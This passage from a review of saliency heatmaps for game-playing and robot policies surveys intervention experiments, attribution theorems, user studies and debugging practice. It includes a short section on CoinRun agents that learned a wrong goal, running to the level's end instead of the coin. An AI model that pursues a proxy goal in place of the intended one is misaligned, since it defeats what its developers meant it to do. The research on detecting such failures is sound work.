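| Distortion | Change | Stay the same | Stay the same | Adding noise that people cannot see |
| Semantics-preserving | Change | Change | Stay the same | Mirroring the board |
| Fat-hand | Change | Change | Change | Teleporting the player |

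Blurring or masking a patch usually distorts the picture. A semantics-preserving change is the best test of a claim because it produces a picture the game itself could draw. A change is "fat-hand", a term from causal modelling, if it alters more than the tester meant to. Whether a change is fat-hand depends on the claim being tested. For example, teleporting the player is a poor test of a claim about the player's surroundings because it replaces all of them at once.

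### Three experiments on Atari agents

Atrey and colleagues tried the method on agents that play Breakout and Amidar, using Toybox, a version of the Atari games in which a tester can edit every object. The agents, now dated, were small image networks without memory, and the games had no randomness. The team made three kinds of heatmap for each agent: gradient maps, the blurring maps of Greydanus and colleagues, and object maps, made by masking a whole object and measuring the change in the action values.

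In Breakout, the researchers shifted the brick pattern sideways. The highlight on the tunnel weakened when the bricks moved left and strengthened when they moved right, though it should have stayed about equally strong if it marked a learned concept of a tunnel. The paddle was on the right, so the tunnel's distance from it might have explained the change. When the researchers also moved the ball and paddle to the far left, the highlight still didn't match the original.

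This result undermines the heatmap as evidence for the claim, but it doesn't show that the claim is false, because the experiment measured the heatmap and not how the paddle moved. The agent might aim at every tunnel, or only at tunnels on the right. A tester could find out by letting the agent play on from the shifted position and counting how often the ball enters the tunnel.

In Amidar, the player fills in a grid of passages while avoiding enemies. The score display was often as bright on the heatmap as the player, which suggested that the agent was using the score to track its route. The team changed the displayed score in four ways: resetting it to zero every 5 to 20 steps, replacing it with a random number at similar intervals, freezing it, and starting it at 3,000 and counting down. They averaged the results over 50 runs of up to 1,000 steps.

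All four changes affected how many points the agent earned, usually because it died early. The display therefore mattered, as the heatmap indicated, although a score of 3,000 at the start of a game may have disrupted the agent just because it was unfamiliar. But the score's brightness on the heatmap changed over time in nearly the same way in the altered games as in the normal ones, so a viewer could not have used it to tell which games would go badly.

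For object maps, the correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness ranged from 0.041 to 0.274. The paper's text describes these correlations as insignificant for all but one intervention, but its appendix lists p-values below 0.001 for three of the four. Even the largest correlation is weak, accounting for less than 8% of the variation. The scoring may also have inflated the correlations. The team set the brightness to zero once an agent had died, so an early death changed both reward and brightness.

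The last experiment concerned Amidar's enemies, which seemed to become brighter as they approached the player. A viewer might conclude that the agent spots nearby enemies in order to avoid them. Atrey and colleagues first recorded distance and brightness over 1,000 frames of normal play, then moved the enemies closer and farther away themselves. In this table of correlations, a negative number means that nearer enemies were brighter:

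| Enemy | Object map, normal play | Object map, enemy moved | Blurring map, normal play | Blurring map, enemy moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.036 | −0.001 | −0.204 | −0.126 |
| 2 | −0.030 | 0.039 | −0.191 | 0.132 |
| 3 | 0.119 | −0.022 | −0.283 | −0.008 |
| 4 | −0.275 | −0.028 | −0.320 | 0.003 |
| 5 | 0.047 | −0.063 | −0.217 | 0.032 |

(The paper prints −0.298 for enemy 2's first entry, but the p-value beside it, 0.35, fits −0.030.)

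With object maps, only enemy 4 clearly fitted the viewer's impression during normal play, and moving it had almost no effect on its brightness. The paper reports no correlation for the blurring maps, yet all five enemies show a modest one in normal play. When the team moved the enemies, only enemy 1's correlation remained distinguishable from zero. Much of the original pattern probably came from something that varied with distance, such as where on the board the player tended to meet an enemy. However, the other four enemies had fewer intervention trials than enemy 1, so weak effects may have gone unnoticed. The experiment did not measure whether the agent avoided anything.

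Atrey and colleagues concluded that heatmaps are an exploratory tool, good for suggesting hypotheses that someone must then test. Their method is still the right one for much newer policies, but they warn against repeated interventions on an agent with memory, so a tester should restart such an agent before each change.

### Moving the cube away from the fixture

In the invented example, the red cube always stood a hand's width to the left of the grey fixture during training, and the heatmap highlights the cube. In the recommended form, the viewer claims that the cube is salient, so the policy has learned to find it by sight, and the gripper will therefore go to the cube wherever the fixture stands.

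Suppose a hand's width is 10 centimetres. The tester leaves the instruction, the camera and the arm's starting posture alone and tries three new layouts. The table gives the gripper's landing point for four possible policies, including one that has memorised a favourite spot:

| What sets the target | Only the fixture moves 10 cm right | Only the cube moves 10 cm left | Both move 10 cm left |
|---|---|---|---|
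| The cube | On the cube | On the cube | On the cube |
| The fixture | 10 cm right of the cube | 10 cm right of the cube | On the cube |
| An equal blend of the two | 5 cm right of the cube | 5 cm right of the cube | On the cube |
| A memorised spot | On the cube | 10 cm right of the cube | 10 cm right of the cube |

Moving only the fixture would not be enough, because a policy that had memorised a spot would pass that test. The layout in which both objects move also serves as a control. If the arm fails there, it may be unable to work in that part of the table, regardless of what it uses to steer.

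A simple formula helps with partial results. Let $c$ be the cube's position, $f$ the fixture's and $m$ the memorised spot, all measured in centimetres from left to right. If the policy blends the three cues, the gripper lands at

$$g = w_c\,c + w_f\,(f - 10) + w_m\,m \qquad w_c + w_f + w_m = 1$$

In every demonstration $c = f - 10$, so the tester cannot separate $w_c$ from $w_f$ using the recordings. Moving the fixture by 10 centimetres while keeping the cube still shifts the landing point by $10\,w_f$. If the landing point shifts by 4 centimetres, $w_f$ is 0.4. The tester should try several distances, because a real policy might follow the fixture when it is close to the cube and ignore it when it is far away, which fixed weights cannot describe.

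The arm may also do something that isn't in the table, such as reaching the cube but fumbling the grasp. In that case, it has found the cube but cannot adapt its movements. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) reports a failure of this kind. A separate component still marked the relocated targets correctly, but the success rate fell, which the paper attributes to the part of the network that produces the movements. If the arm hovers or wanders, the result is inconclusive.

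The tester also has to avoid a fat-hand change, which alters more than the tester intended. A fixture placed between the gripper and the cube becomes an obstacle, and one that hides the cube from the camera removes the cue under test.

If the gripper follows the fixture while the heatmap still highlights the cube, the viewer's sentence is false. The heatmap may be unfaithful, or it may explain only the gripper command, so the developer should compute a new map for the sideways command. If the gripper follows the cube, the sentence holds in the layouts tested. The heatmap could still be unfaithful, since a method that always highlights brightly coloured objects would also have highlighted the cube.

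The number of attempts also matters, because even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true failure rate as high as 26%.

### Robot policies that rely on the old layout

Recent robot benchmarks use the same idea, usually without heatmaps, and their results suggest that the invented arm is realistic. *ManipScope* (2026) points out that the target object occupies only two positions across ten tasks in one part of the LIBERO benchmark. Ten tasks in another part share a single layout. A policy can therefore learn to treat an object's name as a position.

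Policies now succeed on well over 90% of LIBERO's standard tasks. *RageVLA* (2026) describes a harder version, LIBERO-PRO, which changes one factor at a time: the objects' appearance, their positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the table. Strong policies collapse under two of these five changes. Changing the appearance or wording leaves the layout and task unchanged, so a policy that replays its training movements still scores well. When choosing a scene intervention, it helps to ask whether a policy with the suspected fault could pass it.

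*What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt Using Minimal Data?* (2026) swapped the positions of two objects in five LIBERO tasks. Both versions of its policy did well on the original layouts but had a 0% success rate on all five swapped ones. The paper concludes that the new arrangements were too different from the training data. But the success rate doesn't show what went wrong, because a robot would fail whether it reached for an object's old position or couldn't make the new movement.

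Better measurements can separate these failures. *ManipScope* records which object the robot first displaces by 5 centimetres, and whether that object sits where the named object was during training. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) moves the target a short distance and puts a different object in its old place, so a robot that relies on the layout may pick up the wrong object. This change severely reduced success in simulation and on real robots, although the policy π0.5 found the displaced target in one real-robot attempt.

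*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) comes closest to testing whether a heatmap predicts where the arm will move. It moves a bowl, a packet of cream cheese and a wine bottle to six new positions each and leaves their old places empty. It also measures how strongly the word for each object attends to that object's patches in the image. The paper concludes that shortcuts tied to the instruction override visual grounding, so a bright patch on the named object does not guarantee that the arm will reach for it.

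All of these changes happen before the robot starts. *Sequential Planning via Anchored Robotic Keypoints* (2026) instead moves the target during the attempt, either before the arm's first movement, halfway through its approach or just before the gripper closes. As a control, it also runs the procedure with a displacement of zero. Two policies then succeeded in 86.7% and 93.3% of attempts, matching their published averages, so the testing procedure was not causing failures. The same control would be easy to add to a test of the cube and fixture.

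### Why attribution scores may not predict the result

*Impossibility theorems for feature attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves that complete and linear attribution methods, a large family, cannot in general make such experiments unnecessary. A method is complete if its scores sum to the difference between the model's output and a baseline output. It is linear if its scores for a weighted sum of two models equal the same weighted sum of its scores for each model. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values, have both properties.

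The theorem also needs two conditions. First, the class of possible models must be moderately rich, which roughly means that it contains models that behave as required near the input in question and differ elsewhere. Neural networks easily satisfy this condition. Second, the question must concern behaviour in a region around the input, while the baseline involves inputs outside that region. Under these conditions, the scores can fail to improve on random guessing about how the model would behave if the input changed.

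An invented case with one input shows why. Let the input be the position of the fixture and the output be the arm's sideways speed, both on arbitrary scales. The baseline position is 0 and the fixture is now at 10. All three of these policies output 0 at the baseline and 6 now, so any complete method has to give the fixture a score of 6:

| Policy | Output now | Score | Slope now | Output if the fixture moves to 12 |
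|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rises steadily | 6 | 6 | 0.6 | 7.2 |
| Rises until 5, then stays level | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Rises to 9 at position 7, then falls | 6 | 6 | −1 | 4 |

A viewer who sees a large positive score may expect that a further move to the right will increase the speed. That is correct for one policy and wrong for the other two. No one can distinguish the three policies using only the score.

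Bilodeau and colleagues express this as a limit on any yes-or-no test that uses the scores. Sensitivity is the probability that the test says "yes" when the true answer is yes, and specificity is the probability that it says "no" when the true answer is no. In the worst case,

$$\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} \le 1$$

Guessing "yes" with probability $p$, without looking at the policy, gives a sensitivity of $p$ and a specificity of $1-p$, which already sum to 1. The result is about the worst case, and a particular trained policy may be much better behaved, but someone has to establish that separately because the scores don't show it.

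The theorem does not rule out several approaches. A plain gradient gives the correct direction for a tiny change, as the slopes in the table show. If the model is known to be linear, its behaviour at one point determines its behaviour everywhere. The tester can also run the model on changed inputs and check the outputs. This took about 20,000 queries in one of Bilodeau and colleagues' examples. At 0.01 seconds per prediction, the speed reported for the robot policy ACT, that many queries would take a little over three minutes. They would take far longer if each query were a complete attempt at a task.

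Attention rollout and many masking scores are not complete, so this theorem doesn't cover them. This isn't evidence that they work, since a method the theorem doesn't cover can still predict nothing.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, extended the negative results to more methods, including gradients. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the model's output alone had left possible. For differentiable functions in general, a gradient is not informative, because a function can have any slope at one point and still take the same values at any finite sample of other points. A gradient becomes informative if there is a limit on how fast the function's slope can change, but a limit on how steep the function can be is not enough.

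If the slope changes by at most $\beta$ per unit, standard calculus gives

$$|f(x+h) - f(x) - f'(x)\,h| \le \tfrac{1}{2}\beta h^2$$

With a slope of 0.6 and $\beta = 0.02$, moving the fixture by 2 units changes the output by 1.2, give or take 0.04, and moving it by 10 units changes the output by 6, give or take 1. A gradient map with such a bound would support a definite claim about small movements, but developers rarely know $\beta$ for a robot policy. The proofs also concern tabular data, not images.

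Günther and colleagues found the same limits when a user receives any finite number of explanations. Scene interventions have a related weakness. Testing with the fixture at 5, 10 and 15 centimetres shows what the arm does at those distances, but predicting what it does at 12 requires assuming that its behaviour changes smoothly with distance.

### Testing a written explanation claim by claim

Language models can now turn the output of explanation tools into fluent prose, which makes untested claims easier to produce. *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026; XAI stands for explainable AI) proposes FAX, a system that tests its own draft before showing it to the user. A language model first calls several tools, including SHAP, and drafts an answer. It then splits the draft into claims and checks the doubtful ones with up to three tool calls each. The checking tools edit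 the game state and run the policy on the result. The final answer keeps the claims that pass, drops or rewrites those that fail, and leaves out or qualifies those that remain unresolved.

For example, a draft explanation might be that an agent made a stone pickaxe because it was prioritising iron. FAX can remove the iron from the state and run the policy again. If the agent still makes the pickaxe, the result contradicts the explanation.

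To evaluate the system, Kim and colleagues built CRAFTER-XAI-Bench from Crafter, a two-dimensional game resembling Minecraft. They trained three agents with different rewards, so that one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. The benchmark has 41 scenarios, each with an agent, a state and a question such as "When will the model sleep?" General knowledge of the game is not enough to answer these questions, because the three agents can make the same move for different reasons.

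| Method | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| FAX | 0.46 | 0.97 |
| Dashboard of explanation tools | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| Language model using tools freely | 0.18 | 0.99 |
| FAX without the testing stage | 0.17 | 0.99 |
| Plain language model | 0.14 | 0.99 |

The plain language model's answers were almost perfectly fluent but the least faithful of all. Access to the tools made little difference when the model was not required to test its claims. Asking the model to reflect on its draft and rewrite it did not help either, with a score of 0.18.

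The faithfulness score measures how well an explanation predicts the agent's actions. Another language model reads the explanation and writes five predictions, each giving an edit to the state and the action the agent should then take. Software makes the edits and runs the agent, and the score is the fraction of correct predictions. A score of 0.46 means that more than half of the predictions were wrong. The score doesn't measure what fraction of the explanation's statements are true.

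The main weakness is that the tests for each explanation are drawn from its own claims, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes the agent's whole strategy. FAX may also have an advantage when its answer reports the result of an edit it has already tried, because the evaluator can turn that result into a prediction that is certain to succeed. In separate experiments on tabular data, Kim and colleagues reduced the credit for predictions copied from the explanation, but they describe no such reduction for Crafter. Testing every explanation on the same fixed set of edited states would make the comparison fairer.

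FAX stays ahead in other checks, but they make the size of its lead uncertain. When Kim and colleagues rescored the same FAX answers, they got 0.40, compared with 0.18 for the unrevised drafts. With a smaller language model as evaluator, FAX scored 0.28 and the dashboard 0.17. The study had no human readers and no control in which an agent makes as many edits without targeting particular claims.

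The experiments on tabular data also show how general knowledge can pass for a faithful explanation. The plain language model scored 0.74 and FAX 0.70, where guessing gives about 0.5. Kim and colleagues then retrained each classifier without its most important input, such as glucose in a model that predicts diabetes. FAX scored about the same as before (0.71). The plain language model fell to 0.60 according to the results table, or 0.68 according to the text, apparently because it had been describing what a sensible classifier would do.

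FAX edits a list of 104 named features, such as the amount of wood the agent is carrying, but a robot's camera image has no such list. A simulator can provide one, but with real footage the tester has to alter the picture. Foutter and colleagues used an image generator to add hazards, such as a fire or a falling cyclist, to 66 real driving scenes, then tested whether driving policies changed both their written reasoning and their planned paths. This is a weaker test than changing the scene itself, because none of the policies had trained on generated images and no car carried out the plans.

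Their best policy's reasoning responded appropriately in 12 scenes (18.2%) and its path in 21 (31.8%), but both did in only 5 (7.6%). If the reasoning and the path had responded independently, both would have responded appropriately in about 4.

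## Developers: finding faults and wrong goals

A heatmap is useful to a developer if it helps them find what is wrong with a policy. The better studies test this by giving people an agent whose fault or goal the researchers already know, and counting how many people identify it.

### Naming the goal of a Ms. Pac-Man agent

Towers, Du and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, ran the most direct test (XRL stands for explainable reinforcement learning). They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari maze game, each with a different reward:

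- Eat dots: +1 for each dot.
- Eat energy pills and ghosts: +1 for each pill, and +1 for each ghost eaten while a pill makes it edible.
- Survive: +0.5 for every time step alive.
- Lose a life: −0.5 for every time step alive, so the agent does best by dying quickly.

A developer faces a similar puzzle when a reward turns out to encourage something that nobody intended.

The 100 participants came from Prolific, a crowdsourcing website. They each answered 16 questions, four for each type of explanation. Each question showed a game screen with an explanation of one agent's decision, and the participant picked the agent's goal from the list of four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants also rated each type of explanation from 1 to 5.

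| Explanation | Accuracy | Rated ease of naming the goal | Rated understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar training situation | 53.0% | 3.23 | 3.56 |
| Rewards the agent expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 2.61 | 3.01 |
| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 3.06 | 3.50 |
| SARFA heatmap | 22.5% | 2.72 | 3.23 |

With 400 answers per explanation, random guesses would usually be right about 21% to 29% of the time, so people who saw the heatmaps did no better than chance.

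Their mistakes followed a pattern, however, with the most popular answer wrong for all four goals. Participants most often mistook the agent trained to lose a life for one that eats dots (37 of 100 answers). Towers and colleagues suggest that people expect an agent to need the same parts of the screen as they would for a given goal, and so make consistent mistakes when it doesn't. A heatmap also doesn't show the direction of an effect, so the agent could be fleeing a bright ghost or trying to hit it.

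Participants clearly beat chance on all four goals only with the videos, where accuracy ranged from 40.5% for eating dots to 69.3% for pills and ghosts. The expected rewards' lead came from a single goal. With them, participants recognised the agent trained to lose a life 50.5% of the time, probably because it was the only one with negative expected rewards, but were close to guessing on the other three goals.

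After each answer, participants stated how confident they were. This table gives the accuracy at each level, with the number of answers in brackets:

| Stated confidence | Video | Expected rewards | Next action | SARFA heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very unconfident | 80.0% (5) | 56.2% (16) | 55.6% (9) | 21.4% (14) |
| Unconfident | 31.2% (32) | 30.6% (72) | 28.6% (42) | 16.9% (83) |
| Neutral | 48.9% (92) | 32.6% (132) | 28.7% (129) | 25.2% (115) |
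| Confident | 55.9% (213) | 36.9% (149) | 29.7% (172) | 23.8% (143) |
| Very confident | 60.3% (58) | 35.5% (31) | 20.8% (48) | 24.4% (45) |

People who saw a heatmap felt confident or very confident about 188 of their 400 answers, but only 24% of those answers were right. Participants' ratings of the explanations were also a poor guide to accuracy. They felt they understood the action sentences almost as well as the videos, but were 24 percentage points less accurate with them. They rated the expected rewards lowest, although these led to more correct answers than anything except the videos.

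The study is limited as evidence about developers. Its participants were members of the public, and probably few had debugged policies professionally. A model that included their knowledge of AI and of the game, along with age, gender and education, explained only 22% of the variation in accuracy. Participants saw one still heatmap at a time, whereas a developer with a live overlay sees hundreds of frames and watches what the agent does next. The question also put SARFA at a disadvantage, because SARFA explains a single action and not a long-term goal. The videos showed much more of the agent's behaviour than the other explanations did, and no group watched ordinary footage of the agents playing, which might have worked as well. Some participants found the task or the explanations confusing, and the study used only one game.

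The result is good evidence that a non-expert can't read an agent's goal from a single heatmap, but it is much weaker evidence about what an engineer could learn from an afternoon of working with a live heatmap.

### Cases in which heatmaps helped

Heatmaps have done better when the fault involved a specific part of the screen. Greydanus and colleagues showed 31 students two Breakout agents. One had learned to use the hint pixels at the top of the screen, while the other had trained with random values in those pixels and so had to rely on the ball and paddle. The researchers themselves could not tell the agents apart by watching them play.

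Of the 31 students, 11 (35.5%) correctly picked the second agent as the more robust one after watching ordinary videos, and 18 (58.1%) did so after watching the same videos with heatmaps. With heatmaps, 21 also said that the first agent relied mainly on the hint pixels. Everyone saw the heatmap videos second, so some of the gain may come from having watched the agents twice. The fault was also ideal for a heatmap to reveal, because no sound strategy needs a strip of dots above the playing area. By contrast, all four Ms. Pac-Man agents could sensibly depend on the same dots and ghosts.

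Greydanus and colleagues also used heatmaps on agents that were failing for unknown reasons. In the heatmaps, several half-trained Ms. Pac-Man agents seemed to track the corridors and ignore the ghosts. This led the researchers to check the reward and find that the agent lost nothing when a ghost caught it. But they do not report retraining the agents with a penalty for being caught, so it is unclear whether the missing penalty caused the failures.

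In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) went further by editing the network to test their reading of the attributions. Their agent played CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels in which the player dodges buzzsaws and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is the only reward, so the agent's state value is roughly its estimated chance of finishing the level. Their interface attributed this value to a hidden layer, separated what raised the value from what lowered it, and used a different colour for each type of object.

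The agent failed about one level in 200, and the researchers could usually work out why. In one case, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw and the agent, which had no memory, jumped into the buzzsaw. The researchers also looked for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the agent's value estimate implied. At one such moment, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% because a yellow-brown shape in the background resembled a coin.

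They then edited the weights so that the agent would stop responding to the feature they had identified as buzzsaws. If they were right, the agent should hit more buzzsaws and otherwise play as before. A second edit did the same for enemies moving left. They ran each version on 10,000 levels and recorded what ended the failed ones:

| Agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other |
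|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Edited to ignore buzzsaws | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Edited to ignore enemies moving left | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Both edits had the predicted effect. Enemies can turn round, which may explain the extra failures with enemies moving right. But the explanation was incomplete. When Hilton and colleagues made the buzzsaws invisible, the original agent hit them in 32.20% of levels. The buzzsaw edit had caused only about 40% as many extra collisions, so the agent must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that were not visible in the interface.

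The method also depended on varied training. Two researchers judged an average of 20% of the features interpretable in agents trained on 100 levels, and 84% in agents trained on 100,000. These judgements were subjective, and the researchers could partly guess which agent was which. If the pattern is general, a robot policy trained on a few table layouts, which is likely to have learned a shortcut, will also be hard to interpret.

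CoinRun also provides an example of a wrong goal. The coin normally stands at the end of the level, so an agent can earn full reward by running to the end. *Empirical Observations of Objective Robustness Failures* (jbkjr and Langosco, 2021) describes agents trained this way that often ran past the coin when it was somewhere else. This failure became rarer when more of the training levels had a randomly placed coin. An attribution can correctly show that the coin raises the value estimate, but the coin would do so whether the agent was pursuing it or using it as a sign that the end was near. Developers can distinguish these two cases by moving the coin and checking whether the agent still goes to it.

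### Shortcuts that nobody suspected

The students in the hint-pixel study could see the suspicious pixels in every frame, but a developer may have no image that contains the cue, or may not recognise it as one. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied this problem in image classifiers. They planted shortcuts in the training images, such as a hospital tag on the hand X-rays of children who had not reached puberty. They counted a network as relying on the tag if adding it to other X-rays switched the network's prediction to the pre-puberty group more than 85% of the time.

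The heatmaps highlighted the tag when an X-ray contained it. On X-rays without a tag, they gave no clear warning because there was nothing to highlight. The methods struggled with a blurred background even when the blur was present, probably because blur has no outline that a viewer would notice.

False alarms were common too. Adebayo and colleagues scored each heatmap on how closely it matched an ideal one that marked only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match. In a task about dog breeds, plain gradient maps scored 0.71 for a network that relied on the tag and 0.76 for one that ignored it. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told from that which network was faulty.

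They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For the faulty classifier, the median answer was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw heatmaps. Warning people about possible shortcuts did not change either figure. Heatmaps made people more hesitant, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median fell to 2 only when people had a warning and used TCAV, which measures how much a network depends on a concept the user names in advance.

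*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues, more optimistically, that some explanations may reveal shortcuts nobody suspected. But researchers test this by comparing networks with and without a known shortcut, and a developer with one suspect policy has no clean copy to compare it with.

Developers may also want to check whether simpler evidence is enough. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) replaced human participants with a neural network that had to detect four kinds of bug in a dog-breed classifier. The network was right 50–65% of the time when given heatmaps, and more than 95% of the time when given only the classifier's prediction.

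### Moving a robot policy's activations between tasks

Some faults in a robot policy don't correspond to any part of the image. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) describe a policy that reliably puts a can of soup in a basket. When they moved the basket five centimetres to the left, the policy put the soup on the floor. They wanted to know whether such policies find objects or replay movements tied to particular places.

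In their main experiment, the researchers recorded the network's internal activations while a robot completed task A. They then gave the robot a different scene and the instruction for task B, and overwrote the network's activations at every step with the recorded ones. If the recorded activations represented "go to the object", the robot's arm should go to an object in the new scene. If they represented a place, the arm should repeat its path from task A.

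With the policy π0.5, the arm's movements resembled task A more than task B in 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, compared with 45.5% for random activations of the same size, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The main figure was also above 96% for two other policies, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, but only 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA. These figures exclude steps that resembled both tasks about equally. Including them reduces the lowest of the three high figures to 52.8%.

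Grant and colleagues repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a real arm. The recorded activations made the arm perform the other task in all 26 attempts in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other, compared with none of 49 attempts without them. They then moved the object 10–15 centimetres from its position during the recording. In all 50 attempts, the arm went to the old position, where it picked up the wrong block or closed on empty air.

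They conclude that the policy has learned movements bound to coordinates, but the experiment supports only a narrower conclusion. Overwriting the last two of the action expert's 18 layers with recorded activations left almost no computation that could have used the new scene, so near-perfect replay would be expected however the policy normally finds its target. Without the recorded activations, the real arm did go to the displaced object. Moving the objects, as the LIBERO-PRO benchmark does, gives better evidence that these policies rely on position.

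Comparing parts of the network is more informative. In SmolVLA, activations moved within the action expert sent the arm to the wrong places, and their original task overrode the current one in 78.6% of cases. For activations moved within the vision-language part, the override rate was only 25.6%, and the arm mostly stalled. In four of the five policies, editing the vision-language part also restored the right goal when the robot had no instruction. A developer could use these results to decide which part of a network to repair.

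Grant and colleagues also changed the instructions. When told not to do a task, π0.5 did it anyway in 29 of 30 attempts. Yet a simple classifier could identify the type of instruction from the policy's late layers with over 99% accuracy. The information was in the network but had little effect on the movement.

A heatmap could at best have hinted at these faults. The soup can could be bright whether the policy locates the can or only uses it to recognise which memorised movement to make. If the basket were dark in a faithful heatmap, a developer might suspect that its position didn't matter. Scores for the words of the instruction might also show that "not" had little influence. But moving the basket five centimetres tests directly whether its position matters, takes a few seconds and requires no access to the network.

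### Engineers with a live overlay

No published study seems to have compared how many faults engineers find in a robot policy with and without a live heatmap overlay. Researchers usually demonstrate heatmaps themselves, often on policies whose faults they already know. Luo, Green and colleagues (2018), in *Visual Diagnostics for Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy Development*, deliberately trained a simulated drone to fly only forward or right. The heatmaps highlighted the horizon more than the cubes the drone was supposed to collect. This was a reasonable clue, but counting the drone's actions would have exposed the fault immediately. Kube, Hadwiger and Meisen (2025), in *Beyond performance*, used a modified version of Grad-CAM to investigate why the robot policy Octo did badly in simulation, and traced the problem to weak visual generalisation and a poor connection between words and objects.

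An engineer using an overlay would also have to cope with odd heatmaps from policies that work. In *Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026), a robot picks up a nut and fits it in place, but the highlight moves away from the nut as the robot lifts it. Policies that use past observations produced less intuitive maps than a policy that does not.

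The closest objective study of developers is *Toward Debugging Deep Reinforcement Learning Programs with RLExplorer* (2024), which tested a tool that diagnoses faults in training programs but draws no heatmaps. The study planted five faults in a program and gave 15 experts 15 minutes to find them by hand, then counted the additional faults they found with RLExplorer. The same design would work for a live overlay, preferably with half of the engineers using the overlay first.

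Two other tools have helped people find planted faults in game agents. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021) generated images showing how a Space Invaders screen would have to change for the agent to choose a different action, and highlighted the changes. The study used two agents, one of which could not see its own ship. After watching both play, 17 of 30 non-experts picked the faulty agent and none could name the fault. With the generated images, 27 picked the faulty agent and 18 named the fault. Another 30 people instead saw real frames from earlier games, which often differed from the current screen in many ways. The number of them who picked the faulty agent fell from 19 to 14, although this fall could be chance.

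*ASQ-IT* (2023) let people request videos of an agent in situations they chose from menus. Eight people used it to look for the event that triggered an agent's faulty behaviour, while five others watched a fixed set of highlights. According to *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025), six of the eight recognised the trigger as soon as they asked to see it. The other five had to hope it would appear in the highlights. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that developers gain a lot from choosing which situation to see next.

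### From a heatmap to a fix

Suppose the robot arm has started to miss the red cube. The developer should first collect recordings of failures and similar successes, then compute heatmaps offline for the command that went wrong, here the sideways movement. If the grey fixture is bright in both sets of heatmaps, it may be causing the failures. The cause may also be something the heatmap cannot show, such as the joint readings or the wording of the instruction.

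Next, the developer writes down a hypothesis before touching anything on the table. It has to be specific enough to turn out wrong, such as "the landing point will follow the fixture" rather than "the policy is confused by the fixture". The developer then tests it by moving the fixture and the cube, separately and together.

A developer who suspects that the instruction is causing a fault can change its wording instead of the scene. Abbas and Seraj (2026) did this with a π0.5 policy in simulation in *Distilling Instructions into Weights*. When told to "put the cube then the banana in the bowl", the policy picked up the cube but usually let go before reaching the bowl. They replayed 21 of these decisions to let go, changing only the wording and keeping the images, robot state and random noise the same. Renaming the cube made no difference, but when they moved "in the bowl" next to "cube",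 at most three of the 21 releases remained. The policy had apparently applied "in the bowl" only to the banana, which no heatmap of the camera image could have shown.

The fix should address the cause that the test confirmed. For the arm, that means recording new demonstrations with the fixture in many places. Abbas and Seraj edited the network's weights so that it would process the original instruction like the clearer one. Successes rose from 27 to 106 on 128 new starting positions, while a random edit of the same size did not help. In a comparison on 64 starting positions, the edited policy succeeded 50 times, and the unedited policy with the clearer instruction succeeded 57 times, so a developer who is free to reword the instruction should try that first.

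They also gave seven faulty tasks to seven separate Claude Opus agents, which could inspect and edit the network. Only one agent's fix passed the final test, and that agent had found the cause by trying other wordings.

Retesting takes more attempts than most developers would expect. Abbas and Seraj ran one unchanged policy twice from the same 16 starts, and it succeeded 14 times in the first run and 8 times in the second. They estimate that a comparison over 64 matched starts can reliably detect a difference of about 19 percentage points, and that detecting a difference of 10 points takes 256 starts. Developers should retest from starts they did not use to choose the fix, and should run the old policy again alongside the new one.

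The retest should measure success at the whole task as well as the original fault. In a cube-stacking task, one edit reduced the number of times the gripper closed on empty air, the fault it targeted, from 73 to 5. But in the final test the policy completed the stack only 39 times out of 64, compared with 35 before, because it still could not place the third cube accurately.

The arm's retest should include both the ordinary layout and fixture positions that appear in neither the new demonstrations nor the earlier tests. A new heatmap can't replace the retest, because the cube was already bright in the heatmap when the arm was steering by the fixture.

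## Educators: what learners come to understand

A student who watches a heatmap over a robot's camera view might learn how that policy decides, how reinforcement learning works in general, or how to do the task, and each needs its own test. To test understanding of the policy, a teacher can ask the student to predict what it will do in a scene the student has not seen. An understanding of reinforcement learning should carry over to other agents, so the teacher can ask how a different agent would behave if its designers changed the reward. To test skill at the task, the teacher should have the student do it alone with the heatmap switched off.

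### Heatmaps and reward bars in a strategy game

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, tested what 124 people learned about one agent. None of the participants were computer science students or had taken an AI course. The agent played a simple strategy game in which it had to attack an object in one of four quarters of the map. The researchers randomly assigned participants, by session, to four groups, which saw heatmaps, reward bars, both or neither.

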